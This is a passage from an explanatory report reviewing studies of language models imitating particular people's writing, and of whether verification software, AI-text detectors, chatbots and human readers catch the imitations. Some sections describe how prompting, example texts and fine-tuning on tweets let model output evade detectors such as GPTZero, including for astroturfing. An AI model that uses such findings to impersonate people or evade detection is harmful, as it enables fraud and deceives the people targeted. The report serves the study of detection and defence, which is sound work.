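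Some methods rejected imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher for imitations than for other people's emails, and the rate for n-gram tracing was 40% higher. These are relative increases, and a rejection rate can't exceed 100%, so LUAR must have rejected at most 59% of other people's emails (1/1.69), and n-gram tracing at most 71%. The increases are large partly because both methods did badly on those genuine emails. LambdaG and the impostors method, by contrast, accepted imitations slightly more often than they accepted other people's writing.

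### People repeat themselves

Zeng and Nini suggest that the imitations stood out because people repeat themselves and GPT-4o repeated itself less. They cut the texts to equal length and compared them on three measures:

- The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. *The car needs the part* has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8.
- Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where *p* is each word's share of the text. It is higher when a text uses many words about equally often.
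- Compressed size is the number of bytes left after a program has replaced repeated stretches with shorter codes.

On all three measures, the imitations were more varied than the target's own writing in emails, text messages and tweets. This fits the n-gram tracing results, because if Deb repeats the same few phrases and the imitations use new wording each time, the two will share fewer sequences. An examiner who only looked for words Deb would never use could miss this difference, because every phrase in the imitation might be one she could have written.

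The rewriting task may have exaggerated the effect. Zeng and Nini compared the imitations with the target's writing but not with the text that GPT-4o was rewriting, so some of the variety may have come from that text. Some of the original author's phrases may also have survived and counted against the imitation. An unusually varied source text probably doesn't fully explain the pattern, because it held in all three collections. Zeng and Nini also left GPT-4o's randomness settings, which affect how varied its output is, at their defaults.

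### Six newer models and 100 reviewers

The next experiment avoided the rewriting problem by having models write new texts. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 Amazon product reviewers. Each model read three reviews by the target, about 2,100 words in total, and then wrote a review of 600 to 900 words about a different kind of product. The experiment used a simple prompt to learn the reviewer's style and a more detailed one that listed aspects of style to match and prohibited copying sentences or phrases.

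Gupta and Ishihara scored the results with LUAR, after checking it on genuine reviews. In about 96% of comparisons, two reviews by the same person were closer together than two by different people. The average distance was 0.197 for the same person and 0.371 for different people, and a threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups. An imitation passed if its distance from the target's reviews was below that threshold. The table also lists how many sentences in each model's reviews exactly matched one in the examples.

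| Model | Passed, simple prompt | Passed, detailed prompt | Copied sentences, simple prompt | Copied sentences, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 | 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 | 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 | 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 | 47 |

Across both prompts, Gemini passed 32.5% of the time and the other models between 0% and 2.5%, but Gemini copied heavily, even when told not to. People naturally repeat themselves to some extent. When Gupta and Ishihara compared three of each person's reviews with that person's other three, they found 58 exact matches in total across the 100 people. Gemini's reviews had about twelve times as many.

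Gemini also adapted sentences to the new product. One reviewer had written "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and Gemini replaced *fitbit* with *the developers*. Together, the two versions contain ten different three-word sequences and share five of them, so their Jaccard score is 0.5. Gupta and Ishihara found the highest score between each target's reviews and the corresponding imitations. These scores averaged more than 0.9 for Gemini, compared with 0.33 between a person's own reviews.

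Gupta and Ishihara conclude that copying largely explains Gemini's success. They didn't repeat the test without the copied sentences, so it isn't clear how many imitations would still have passed. Grok's results also suggest that copying helped, since its few successes disappeared when the detailed prompt stopped most of its copying. However, the numbers are small, and the prompt changed other things too.

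An examiner who has the original messages can easily find copying with a text search. Sam may have more trouble spotting it, because a sentence copied from one of Deb's old messages will sound exactly like her, and he probably won't remember reading it.

Results from the other models support the repetition explanation. Most of these models shared fewer phrases with the target's reviews than those reviews shared with one another. GPT-5.2's average highest Jaccard score was about 0.15 with either prompt. The simple prompt didn't forbid copying, so instructions alone can't explain the low score. These models seem to have taken mainly tone and vocabulary from the examples, while the reviewers repeatedly reused whole phrases.

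### Why consistent writers were easier to imitate

Gupta and Ishihara also found that five of the six models imitated a reviewer significantly more closely when that reviewer's own reviews were more alike. The correlation was strongest for Gemini, at 0.66, and ranged from about 0.37 to 0.51 for the other four. DeepSeek's correlation was weaker and not significant.

One likely reason is that consistent examples all show the model the same style. Someone who writes chatty reviews of toys and terse reviews of cables gives the model conflicting examples, and a new review that resembles one set will differ from the other.

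Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR distances to measure both consistency and success, which may account for part of the correlation. Even an imitation at the exact centre of six scattered reviews would be further from them on average than one at the centre of six similar reviews. When they tested whether similarity of topic helped, they measured it with other tools to avoid this overlap, but they didn't do so for consistency.

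Reviewers with more distinctive styles were not reliably harder or easier to imitate. Someone with unusual writing habits may therefore be no harder to imitate than someone who writes like most people, if both are equally consistent.

The models would probably pass less often with typical reviewers. Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144, and these people should have been relatively easy to imitate. The average distance between reviews by the same person was 0.131 in this group, compared with 0.197 in the whole pool. The threshold was also generous for such consistent writers, since an imitation could pass while being twice as far from the target's reviews as those reviews were from one another.

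### Everyday writers in four genres

In Wang and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, neural networks trained on genuine writing by the people it imitated accepted 96% of its emails and 64% of its forum posts. The networks correctly judged 88% to 91% of genuine pairs. As with the emails, much of the acceptance probably came from shared content, because the networks still accepted 57% of the forum posts when GPT-4o had no samples of the person's writing.

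Wang and colleagues also ran an attribution test, in which a program ranked all the authors in a collection by how likely they were to have written a text. This test is harder to pass on subject matter alone. The table shows how often the program ranked the imitated author in the top five for GPT-4o's imitations, and the real author in the top five for genuine texts.

| Genre | Authors | Guessing | GPT-4o without samples | GPT-4o with samples | Genuine texts |
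|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 50 | 10% | 84% | 87% | 95% |
| Emails | 150 | 3% | 29% | 60% | 80% |
| Forum posts | 100 | 5% | 19% | 27% | 90% |
| Blogs | 100 | 5% | 17% | 39% | 96% |

For news, a summary of the article was almost enough, probably because each journalist covered particular subjects. For emails, the samples doubled the success rate, so GPT-4o picked up something individual from them. This may have included favourite topics as well as style. GPT-4o's imitations fell furthest short of genuine texts on forums and blogs, where people write more informally and can differ in more ways.

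Wang and colleagues found that varying the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text made the results worse, and the average acceptance rate for emails by three models fell from 95% to 81%. The researchers suspect that samples on one subject show too little of the range of a person's style.

### Why the success rates differ so much

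Gupta and Ishihara report that Alperin and colleagues had more success at impersonation in *Masks and Mimicry* (2025), with rates of up to 78% against verification software, using open models and more strategic attacks. Differences in the targets, the method or the threshold could each explain some of the gap between this figure and the low rates elsewhere.

The choice of target matters, since GPT-4o's imitations passed far more often on emails than on blogs in Wang and colleagues' tests. Zeng and Nini also found email imitations the hardest to reject. But both teams used GPT-4o and Enron emails, so the choice of target can't explain why most of Zeng and Nini's email imitations failed while nearly all of Wang and colleagues' passed. Gupta and Ishihara's reviewers should also have been easier to imitate than most people, yet five of the six models almost always failed.

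In Wang and colleagues' email experiment, each imitation had the same content as a genuine email by the target, while Zeng and Nini's imitations used another person's content. Wang and colleagues also trained their own verification programs, while Zeng and Nini used established methods, three of them on masked text. Shared content is the best-supported explanation for the different results, because Wang and colleagues' programs accepted most of the emails even when GPT-4o had no samples of the target's writing.

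The threshold can explain some of the variation for Gemini. Its reviews had an average distance of 0.300 from the target's, so raising the threshold from 0.265 to 0.300 would probably let about half of them pass. Raising the threshold can't fix the results for the other models. GPT-5.2's average was 0.449, well above the 0.371 between two different people, so a threshold loose enough to accept its typical review would also accept most reviews by the wrong person.

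Method therefore most likely explains the 78% as well, but method here includes both the attack and the software being attacked. The 78% is also a maximum, whereas Gupta and Ishihara's percentages cover every model-written imitation. Simple prompts like those Zeng and Nini and Gupta and Ishihara used are a reasonable model of what a casual swindler would do, but not a determined one. Zeng and Nini acknowledge that someone who had a fine-tuned model, or who could use a verifier's own scores to improve the imitations, might do better.

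### "A machine" or "someone else"

In Gupta and Ishihara's experiment, the reviews by every model except Gemini were on average at least as far from the target's writing as one person's reviews are from another's, and for most models the distance was much greater. A model that missed the target's habits but otherwise wrote like an ordinary reviewer should have been only about as far from the target's writing as a stranger's reviews are. In a map of the embeddings, most models' reviews formed their own clusters, largely separate from human reviews.

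A simple program that looked only at words and word pairs also told the six models and the human reviewers apart with 87% accuracy. Contractions such as *I've* and *don't* were among its most useful cues. Several appear twice in the list of cues, presumably because the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, it relied partly on typography, which a model or an impostor could change without getting closer to the target's style.

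The difference between LUAR and LambdaG in Zeng and Nini's results may have the same cause. A LUAR distance can grow when a text departs from the target's writing in any direction, including towards typical machine prose. LambdaG compares the target with other people, so a machine-like phrase that is improbable in everyone's grammar lowers both the top and bottom of the ratio and has less effect on the score. This would explain why LUAR did better on imitations than on strangers' texts, while LambdaG did slightly worse.

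The imitations still contain something of the individual. In Wang and colleagues' attribution test, the samples moved the right person up the ranking. A machine-like manner should not explain this, since it would count against every author about equally. Mikros describes a similar pattern in GPT-4o's literary imitations, where imitations of the same author grouped together but remained separate from that author's genuine texts. GPT-4o seems to have captured some of what distinguishes one author from another, while adding habits that none of the authors had.

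An examiner who suspects a chatbot could include AI imitations of other people among the reference texts. The likelihood ratio would then compare Deb with someone using a model, as well as with other people. This would still require a lot of text. Zeng and Nini had 2,000 words and punctuation marks of known text and 500 of questioned text for each Twitter user.

A verifier that responds to machine style may also reject a message that Deb wrote and had a chatbot tidy up, and Sam could take the rejection as evidence that a stranger wrote it. None of these experiments included messages that the real author had revised with a chatbot, so their error rates don't cover this case.

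## Machine-text detectors tested on prompted imitations

Sam could use a machine-text detector even if he had none of Deb's old messages. The verification experiments give some reason to expect this to work, since many of the imitations seemed to read like machine text. But a model copying a particular person may drop some of the patterns that detectors rely on.

### How detectors reach a verdict

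Probability-based detectors run a text through a language model and record how predictable each word was. Chatbots tend to choose words that are likely under such a model, while people more often choose unlikely ones. Suppose that after *the car needs* the model gives *to* a probability of 0.5 and *fixed* a probability of 0.001. The base-10 logarithms are −0.3 and −3. The simplest detector, Log-Likelihood, averages these logarithms over the whole text and treats a high average as a sign that a machine wrote it.

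Other detectors refine this idea. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether a text is more predictable than alternative wordings of it. Lastde also measures how much the probabilities vary from word to word, and Entropy measures how uncertain the model's prediction of each word was. None of them needs training on examples of machine-written text.

Trained classifiers, such as GPTZero and Pangram, learn from examples that their developers have labelled as human or machine. Some count words and short phrases. Others adjust the weights of a small language model, such as BERT or RoBERTa, until it separates the two groups, so it is hard to tell which features of a text they respond to.

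The newest approach is to ask a general-purpose chatbot how much of a text came from AI. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, gave models a single document and no tools. They asked the models to list observations with quotations, and to estimate separately how much of the prose and how many of the ideas came from AI.

### Whether they use dialect or personal style

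Probability-based detectors do not identify dialect. A dialect phrase such as *needs fixed* makes a message look more human only because it is improbable, and it has the same effect if a model wrote it on request.

Trained classifiers could learn dialect cues, but their developers seldom aim for this. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN*, summarise a contest between detectors from 24 teams. They count seven systems that used stylistic or grammatical features. The descriptions mention function words, punctuation, sentence length and parts of speech, but not dialect or slang.

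Chatbots mention such cues when they explain their answers. In one of Desai and colleagues' examples, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly judged that a person had written a story's prose, citing slips such as "mistook greatness with size". In another, it used British spelling and "faintly non-native syntax" to help identify a review's author.

These explanations may not reveal what determined the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date from before the first chatbots. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice. A chatbot that cites a dialect word may likewise have reached its verdict for other reasons.

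### Blog posts in another person's style

The probability-based detectors had an average AUROC of 0.32 on the fine-tuned literary imitations. Gao and colleagues also tested them on prompted imitations. They took 1,000 blog posts from 2004 and gave each model the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a post, plus one to three other posts by the same person. The model then continued the post in that person's style. The table compares the results with those for ordinary ChatGPT text. The average covers the seven probability-based detectors, and RoBERTa is a classifier that Gao and colleagues trained on ordinary text.

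| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Log-Likelihood | Lastde | Entropy | Average of seven | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text by ChatGPT | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Blog imitations by Qwen2.5-72B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Blog imitations by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Blog imitations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
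| Blog imitations by GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.59 |

Prompting alone defeated most of the detectors when GPT-4o wrote the imitations, but hardly affected them when Qwen did. Lastde's scores were almost completely reversed for GPT-4o's imitations, while Entropy's were reversed even on ordinary text.

Part of the drop could be due to the genre or the newer models rather than imitation, because Gao and colleagues had no blog posts that the same models had written in their own style. The detectors' average on ordinary text also varied by model. It was 0.87 for ChatGPT and for a Cohere model, but 0.73 and 0.68 for two others.

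### How a cue reverses

Gao and colleagues call this problem the feature-inversion trap. A feature that marks machine text in general can mark human text once a model imitates somebody's style.

In an invented example, a detector looks only at the type-token ratio, which is higher when the wording is more varied. In ordinary articles, people average 0.70 and a chatbot averages 0.60, so the detector flags anything below 0.65. But Deb uses the same few phrases in all her messages, and her ratio is 0.60. A model that imitates her copies her tone but varies its wording more, so its ratio is 0.70. The detector flags Deb and clears the model. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because any threshold that flags the imitation also flags Deb.

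Zeng and Nini found that people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o's imitations of them do. An example from Gao and colleagues fits this finding, though they estimated word variety differently, from how widely a text's words spread out in a language model's internal representation. In ordinary text, people scored 10.0 and machines 6.6, but in passages by Jane Austen and fine-tuned imitations of them, Austen scored 12.0 and the machine 13.1.

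To find the features that reverse most strongly, Gao and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to turn each text into a list of numbers. They subtracted the list for a human text from the list for a machine text, once for ordinary writing (v_G) and once for imitations (v_S). For any direction *w* in this space, they then calculated:

(w · v_G)(w · v_S)

A negative product means that machine text lies on opposite sides of human text in ordinary writing and in imitations. If v_G is (3, 2) and v_S is (−4, 2), the product is −12 for the first number, because its sign reverses, and 4 for the second. The researchers added up the products for many sets of texts and looked for the direction with the lowest total.

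They then tested whether detectors depend on this direction by shuffling words until the texts made no sense. The detectors still tended to separate texts that lay far apart along the direction, but did little better than chance on texts that differed along an unrelated one. This is good evidence that the reversal involves a feature detectors respond to. It is less clear that this feature is word variety, because the researchers measured that on only one author and one model's imitations of her.

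Training RoBERTa on imitations helped it detect other imitations only if they were of the same kind. After training on literary imitations, it detected new ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.99. On the blogs, its AUROC was only 0.68, or 0.72 when it was also trained on ordinary text.

### One-sentence replies on social media

A classifier has a better chance when it is trained on the same models and the same kind of text that it will have to judge. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) did this for replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*. Nine open models, eight of them with only four to eight billion parameters, each wrote one-sentence replies imitating particular users or, on Bluesky, groups of similar accounts. The researchers trained a BERT classifier on equal numbers of human and machine replies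 and tested it on new ones.

When the prompt contained only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The description never made the replies harder to detect, and sometimes made them easier. Giving a model ten of the user's own replies and some relevant earlier posts did make its replies harder to detect, and the best set-ups lowered accuracy to roughly 75% to 85% for the hardest models to detect. Accuracy typically fell another 5 to 10 percentage points when the researchers had each model write 20 replies and used another classifier to choose the most human-looking. Overall, they put detection accuracy at 70% to 80%. The one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, was no harder to detect than the small ones. Models without chatbot training were generally harder to detect than those with it.

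Even 75% accuracy is not much use for judging a single message. If the classifier were equally accurate on human and machine replies, it would flag 75% of machine replies and 25% of human ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If one reply in 20 were machine-written, only about one in seven flagged replies would come from a machine.

### What gave the replies away

Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features that a reader could check, to find out which ones distinguished the replies. A toxicity score, another program's estimate of how abusive a text is, was among the most useful features on all three platforms. The numbers of hashtags and emojis were also important on X, while reply length and word length mattered more on Bluesky and Reddit.

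With the most effective prompts, hashtags and emojis became less useful, presumably because the models had copied the users' habits, and average word length became the best cue on all three platforms. Toxicity remained important on X and Reddit. The models also used emotional words at different rates from people, although on X most of these differences disappeared with the better prompts.

Hashtags and emojis are platform conventions that a model can pick up from a few examples. Word length and emotional tone depend on choices throughout a text, which may be why they were harder to correct. The researchers didn't count dialect features or measure each user's habits separately, so their results describe how machine text differs from human text in general.

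They also found a trade-off between sounding human and matching the meaning of the user's real reply, which they measured with a similarity score on which 1 means the same meaning. The prompts that made replies hardest to detect lowered the median score from 0.34 to 0.28 on Bluesky, from 0.25 to 0.20 on Reddit and from 0.18 to 0.16 on X. Choosing the most similar of 20 replies raised the score to between 0.32 and 0.51, but didn't reliably make replies harder to detect, and the most similar reply was almost never the most human-looking one.

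This matters more to social scientists who want to simulate real people than to an impostor. Somebody posing as Deb needs only a message she might have written, not the one she would have written on a particular day, but it has to include the request for $300 by Friday. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can stick to a request like that and still sound human, because it didn't dictate the content of the models' text.

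### The PAN contests

PAN, a series of text-analysis contests, has tested detectors on longer imitations in its "Voight-Kampff" task. For the 2025 contest, GPT-4o turned each volunteer's writing habits, taken from their essays, into instructions such as "Use very short sentences" or "Add spelling mistakes". Fourteen models then wrote essays to match. They also continued passages from 19th-century novels, imitating the authors' styles. Most texts were about 500 to 700 words long.

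| Detector | Overall score | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning system (trained classifier) | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Word and phrase counts (trained classifier) | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars (probability-based) | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

The overall score is an average of five measures and has a maximum of 1. The organisers supplied the second and third detectors for comparison. Only eight of the 24 teams matched or beat the word-count detector.

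The pastiches of novelists were among the easiest texts to classify, although Gao and colleagues' detectors had failed on imitations of similar authors. One likely reason is that the PAN teams could train their detectors on other pastiches from the same collection. Training on such examples also made RoBERTa effective in Gao and colleagues' experiment. Another difference is that PAN's models were only prompted to imitate the novelists, whereas Gao and colleagues had trained theirs on the imitated authors' books.

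Detectors had more trouble when models changed their voice. When models wrote as if they were seven years old, most detectors missed most of the texts, and the ten best systems did even worse than the rest. Yoda-like word order also caused some trouble, but starting every sentence with an alliteration made no significant difference. Neither the childish voice nor the Yoda-like word order affected the winning system. Its developer had picked the version that did best on other people's text collections, which covered many genres and seven languages.

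Of the styles in the contest, the childish voice is the closest to a sociolect, because it changes vocabulary and grammar to suit an age group. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that the better detectors had overfitted to their training texts. If so, those detectors might also fail when a model is asked to write in Pittsburgh English or AAE, though PAN didn't test either.

A persona alone made little difference here too. Another group of contestants submitted texts designed to fool the detectors, including 22 that a small Qwen model wrote in assigned personas. The detectors missed only 8% of these on average. Yet a persona doubled GPT-4.5's success at passing as human with Jones and Bergen's judges. Software and people evidently respond to different cues, so a detector could still flag a message that sounds human to Sam.

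PAN made imitation an explicit part of its 2026 task by instructing models to "mimic a specific human author" (*Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, PAN, 2026). The test would also include new models and unannounced methods of disguising text. But the detectors received one text at a time, with none of the author's own writing for comparison. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) lists unfamiliar kinds of text as a continuing difficulty.

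One team ran into that difficulty in another of the year's tasks, on written reasoning. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) reports that cues tied to one particular model worked well in training but never appeared in unfamiliar kinds of text. Measures of vocabulary and of how far a program could compress the text still gave usable values, so the team relied on such measures for the Voight-Kampff task. The feature-inversion trap is a reason for caution, because a measure that gives a value for every text can still start pointing to the wrong answer.

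### Frontier models as detectors

Desai and colleagues tested chatbots on 36,427 documents from 24 existing collections, including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the trained detector Pangram 4.1 each identified 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 reliably human English texts, Carbon flagged one as AI-written and Pangram flagged none.

One error in 9,687 is a false positive rate of 0.01%, although with so few errors the true rate could be as high as about 0.06%. A flag from Carbon has a likelihood ratio of roughly 9,400 in favour of a machine at the lower rate and about 1,600 at the higher one, compared with 3 for the social media replies. The false positive rate may be higher on recent writing. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 new news articles that Pangram considered human, but some of those may have been AI-written.

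Chatbots have quickly become better at judging these texts. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.2 (2025) reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) reached 94%. The three models judged both the prose and the ideas correctly 27%, 59% and 91% of the time, respectively. Results from 2024 therefore understate what a reader can now learn by pasting a text into a chatbot.

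The strongest models could also often identify which company's AI had written a story, news article or opinion piece. Fable 5.2 was right for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those by models from eight other developers. This could help an investigator decide which model's dialect habits to look for. However, Fable almost never identified the exact model when the text came from a 2026 model.

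These results don't settle whether chatbots can catch impersonations. Desai and colleagues didn't report detection rates for texts written in a named person's style. Their documents also averaged 751 words, about 20 times the length of the message to Sam, and came from more formal genres than texting. If a chatbot treats slips and odd phrasing as signs of a person, a model that had copied Deb's might mislead it, just as *mee* misled the Finnish judges.

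Even with a correct verdict, Sam might still not know whether Deb sent the message. Fable detected AI prose in 81% of documents where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the text, so it could well flag a genuine request from Deb that a chatbot had tidied up.

### Naming the person behind a text

Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the human author of a text, without giving them a list of candidates or any writing samples. They collected 1,258 new comments from 860 Reddit users. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of the comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released less than two months earlier.

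Success depended heavily on how much the user had posted. Fable was right for 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the previous year, 13% for users with 1 to 50, and 2% for users with none.

The model's familiarity with the writer explains most of this. The researchers separately asked each model to rate its familiarity with each username from 0 to 3. Fable was right in all five runs for 93% of comments by users it rated 3, but for only 0.4% of comments by users it rated 0. More computing effort helped mainly with slightly familiar accounts, where accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest.

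Content can identify a writer as well as style can, so a correct name doesn't prove that the model recognised the style. Fable named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work in public peer reviews, but only 17% of the others. When it attributed a new short story to Joyce Carol Oates, it gave the combination of syntax and subject matter as the deciding factor. Longer stories are probably easier to attribute. Fable named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, with about 30 stories in each group.

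If an investigator asks a model who wrote a suspicious comment, the model may name the claimed user even when the comment is an imitation, because models can imitate accounts they know well. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only a username and a forum, had it write two comments in that user's style, and then asked it who had written each one. Of the 565 accounts, Opus knew 166 well and had already identified them from real comments. It attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user for 74 of these 166 accounts (45%), but for none of the 149 accounts that it neither knew nor could identify.

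The test shows that an imitation can contain enough of a writer's style or favourite subjects for a model to recognise the writer. But Opus was judging its own imitations, so it may only have recognised the idea of the user it had based them on. The researchers didn't ask people who knew the users what they thought of the imitations, or check whether a detector would have flagged them as machine-written.

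Neither naming the person nor this kind of imitation is likely to work for a private person like Deb. An impostor would have to give the model her messages, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data.

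## Experiments with models fine-tuned on a person's or a platform's writing

Prompting leaves a model's own writing habits in place, which helps explain why so many prompted imitations failed. Fine-tuning can change those habits. Researchers have fine-tuned models on ordinary tweets, novelists' books and comments by many Reddit users.

### Tweets before and after fine-tuning

*When Detection Fails* compares 11,000 human tweets with machine-written ones on eleven contentious topics, including abortion, Brexit and Covid-19. The full collection contains 505,159 machine-written posts. The researchers were concerned about astroturfing, in which somebody fakes popular support by posting as many invented people. They generated the posts with two OpenAI models and two small Llama models, as released and after fine-tuning on 800 or 2,000 tweets. The training tweets were from 2019 and covered random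 subjects. The most expensive training run cost about $26.

The researchers measured each tell with the rank-biserial correlation, which is the chance that a random machine tweet has more of a feature than a random human tweet, minus the chance that it has less. It runs from −1 to 1, and the researchers treated values between −0.1 and 0.1 as no real difference. The table shows some results for GPT-4o.

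| Feature | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Emojis | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Length | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Contractions | 0.39 | −0.02 |
| Adverbs | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Verbs such as *think* and *believe* | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Mentions of other users | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| Hashtags | 0.26 | −0.29 |
| Capital letters | −0.15 | −0.18 |

Before fine-tuning, a GPT-4o tweet had more emojis than a human one in at least 92% of pairs. After fine-tuning, emojis no longer helped distinguish the model's tweets from human ones.

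The figure for contractions partly reflects spelling. People often write *cant* without the apostrophe, which the researchers' software didn't count as a contraction, so the released model, with its correct punctuation, seemed to use more contractions than people did. The gap disappeared after fine-tuning, perhaps because the model had also learned to leave out apostrophes. If so, *its* and *dont* in the message from "aunt Deb" are no evidence of a human writer.

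After fine-tuning, the model went from using more hashtags than people to using fewer, so anyone who had learned to suspect tweets with many hashtags would now tend to suspect people. The model may have learned hashtag use well, but from a more ordinary sample. Its training tweets were on random subjects, while many of the human tweets came from collections that other researchers had gathered by searching for particular hashtags.

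After fine-tuning, the models swore about as often as people did, even though the training tweets were mild enough to pass OpenAI's content filter. Swearing therefore no longer helped to identify human writers. Differences in slang between the models and people also shrank.

### Detectors and readers on the same tweets

The detectors classified equal numbers of human and machine tweets, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows their accuracy on tweets from GPT-4o fine-tuned on the larger set.

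| Judge | As released | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on tweets by the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Few investigators would have the classifier's training data, which included thousands of tweets from the model it was tested on. Anyone can get tweets from the released GPT-4o, but a classifier trained on those was right about the fine-tuned model's tweets only 50.5% of the time.

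Tweets from a closely related model were more useful. A classifier trained on output from GPT-4o fine-tuned on 800 tweets was 69.4% accurate on output from the version fine-tuned on 2,000. The researchers still conclude that a related model is a poor substitute for the exact one. Results from the small Llama models are better evidence for this, because the same kind of substitution lowered accuracy from 86% to 78% for one of them.

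The researchers removed links and mentions of other users for these tests because the fine-tuned models produced unrealistic ones. When they were left in, the best classifier's accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o rose from 71.6% to 79.2%. Some platform conventions evidently still helped identify generated text even when its language was hard to distinguish from a person's.

Accuracy also doesn't show how many machine tweets a classifier misses when false alarms must be rare. At a threshold that flagged 1% of human tweets, the classifier caught every tweet by the released GPT-4o but only 12.9% of those by the fine-tuned version. A flag would still favour a machine author by a likelihood ratio of about 13, but most of the fine-tuned model's tweets would go undetected. GPTZero, also set to flag 1% of human tweets, caught only 0.5% of the fine-tuned model's.

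The human readers were 250 people in the United States, recruited online. One group saw human tweets mixed with tweets by the released GPT-4o, and the other saw human tweets mixed with tweets by the fine-tuned version. The researchers discarded the answers of 94 readers who had labelled an obvious fake as human, such as a tweet beginning "As an AI assistant". Since so many readers failed this check, some of the remaining 156 were probably guessing too. That would pull both groups' scores towards 50%, so an attentive reader might do better than 53.9%. The drop between the two groups is more trustworthy because the researchers recruited and screened both in the same way.

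Readers reported looking for formal language, correct grammar, too many emojis and generic content. These cues helped them judge text from the released model but misled them about text from the fine-tuned one.

These experiments concern whether a machine wrote a tweet. The fine-tuned models only had to sound like some Twitter user, and no tweet was presented as coming from a particular person or a speaker of a particular dialect.

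### Models trained on one author's books

Imitating a single writer is a harder test for a fine-tuned model. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all worked from 20 excerpts by the author being imitated, a description of that author's style and a summary of what should happen in the passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

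Readers compared a human imitation with an AI one without knowing which was which. They chose the one that was better written, or the one closer in style to the author's own passage, which they could see. The expert readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 people with college degrees. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are approximate conversions from the published odds ratios.

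| Readers | What they judged | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts | quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

The published odds ratio for the experts' choices on style after fine-tuning is 8.16. This means they chose the AI passage about 2.85 times as often as the human one, not eight times as often. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the preference. A split of 74% to 26% is about 2.85 to 1, and 2.85 squared is about 8.

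In a follow-up, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) report the same reversal. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, but AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These percentages are close to what we would expect from a majority vote of three readers with the experts' preferences on quality. The 28 experts appear to be the same people, so this is not independent confirmation. The follow-up adds interviews with 21 of the writers, many of whom said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing.

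The detectors also missed nearly all of the fine-tuned passages. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and it flagged none of the human passages. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 91% to zero. There were only 30 fine-tuned passages, so 3% is a single text, and Pangram's true rate could be as high as about 17%. That would still be far below 97%, although newer versions of these detectors may do better.

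### Clichés and Spanish slang

Clichés were among the habits that fine-tuning removed. When the models were only prompted, experts tended to reject the passages that Pangram scored as most machine-like. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that the density of clichés accounted for 16.4% of this link, and that clichés and two other measured features together accounted for about a quarter. After fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

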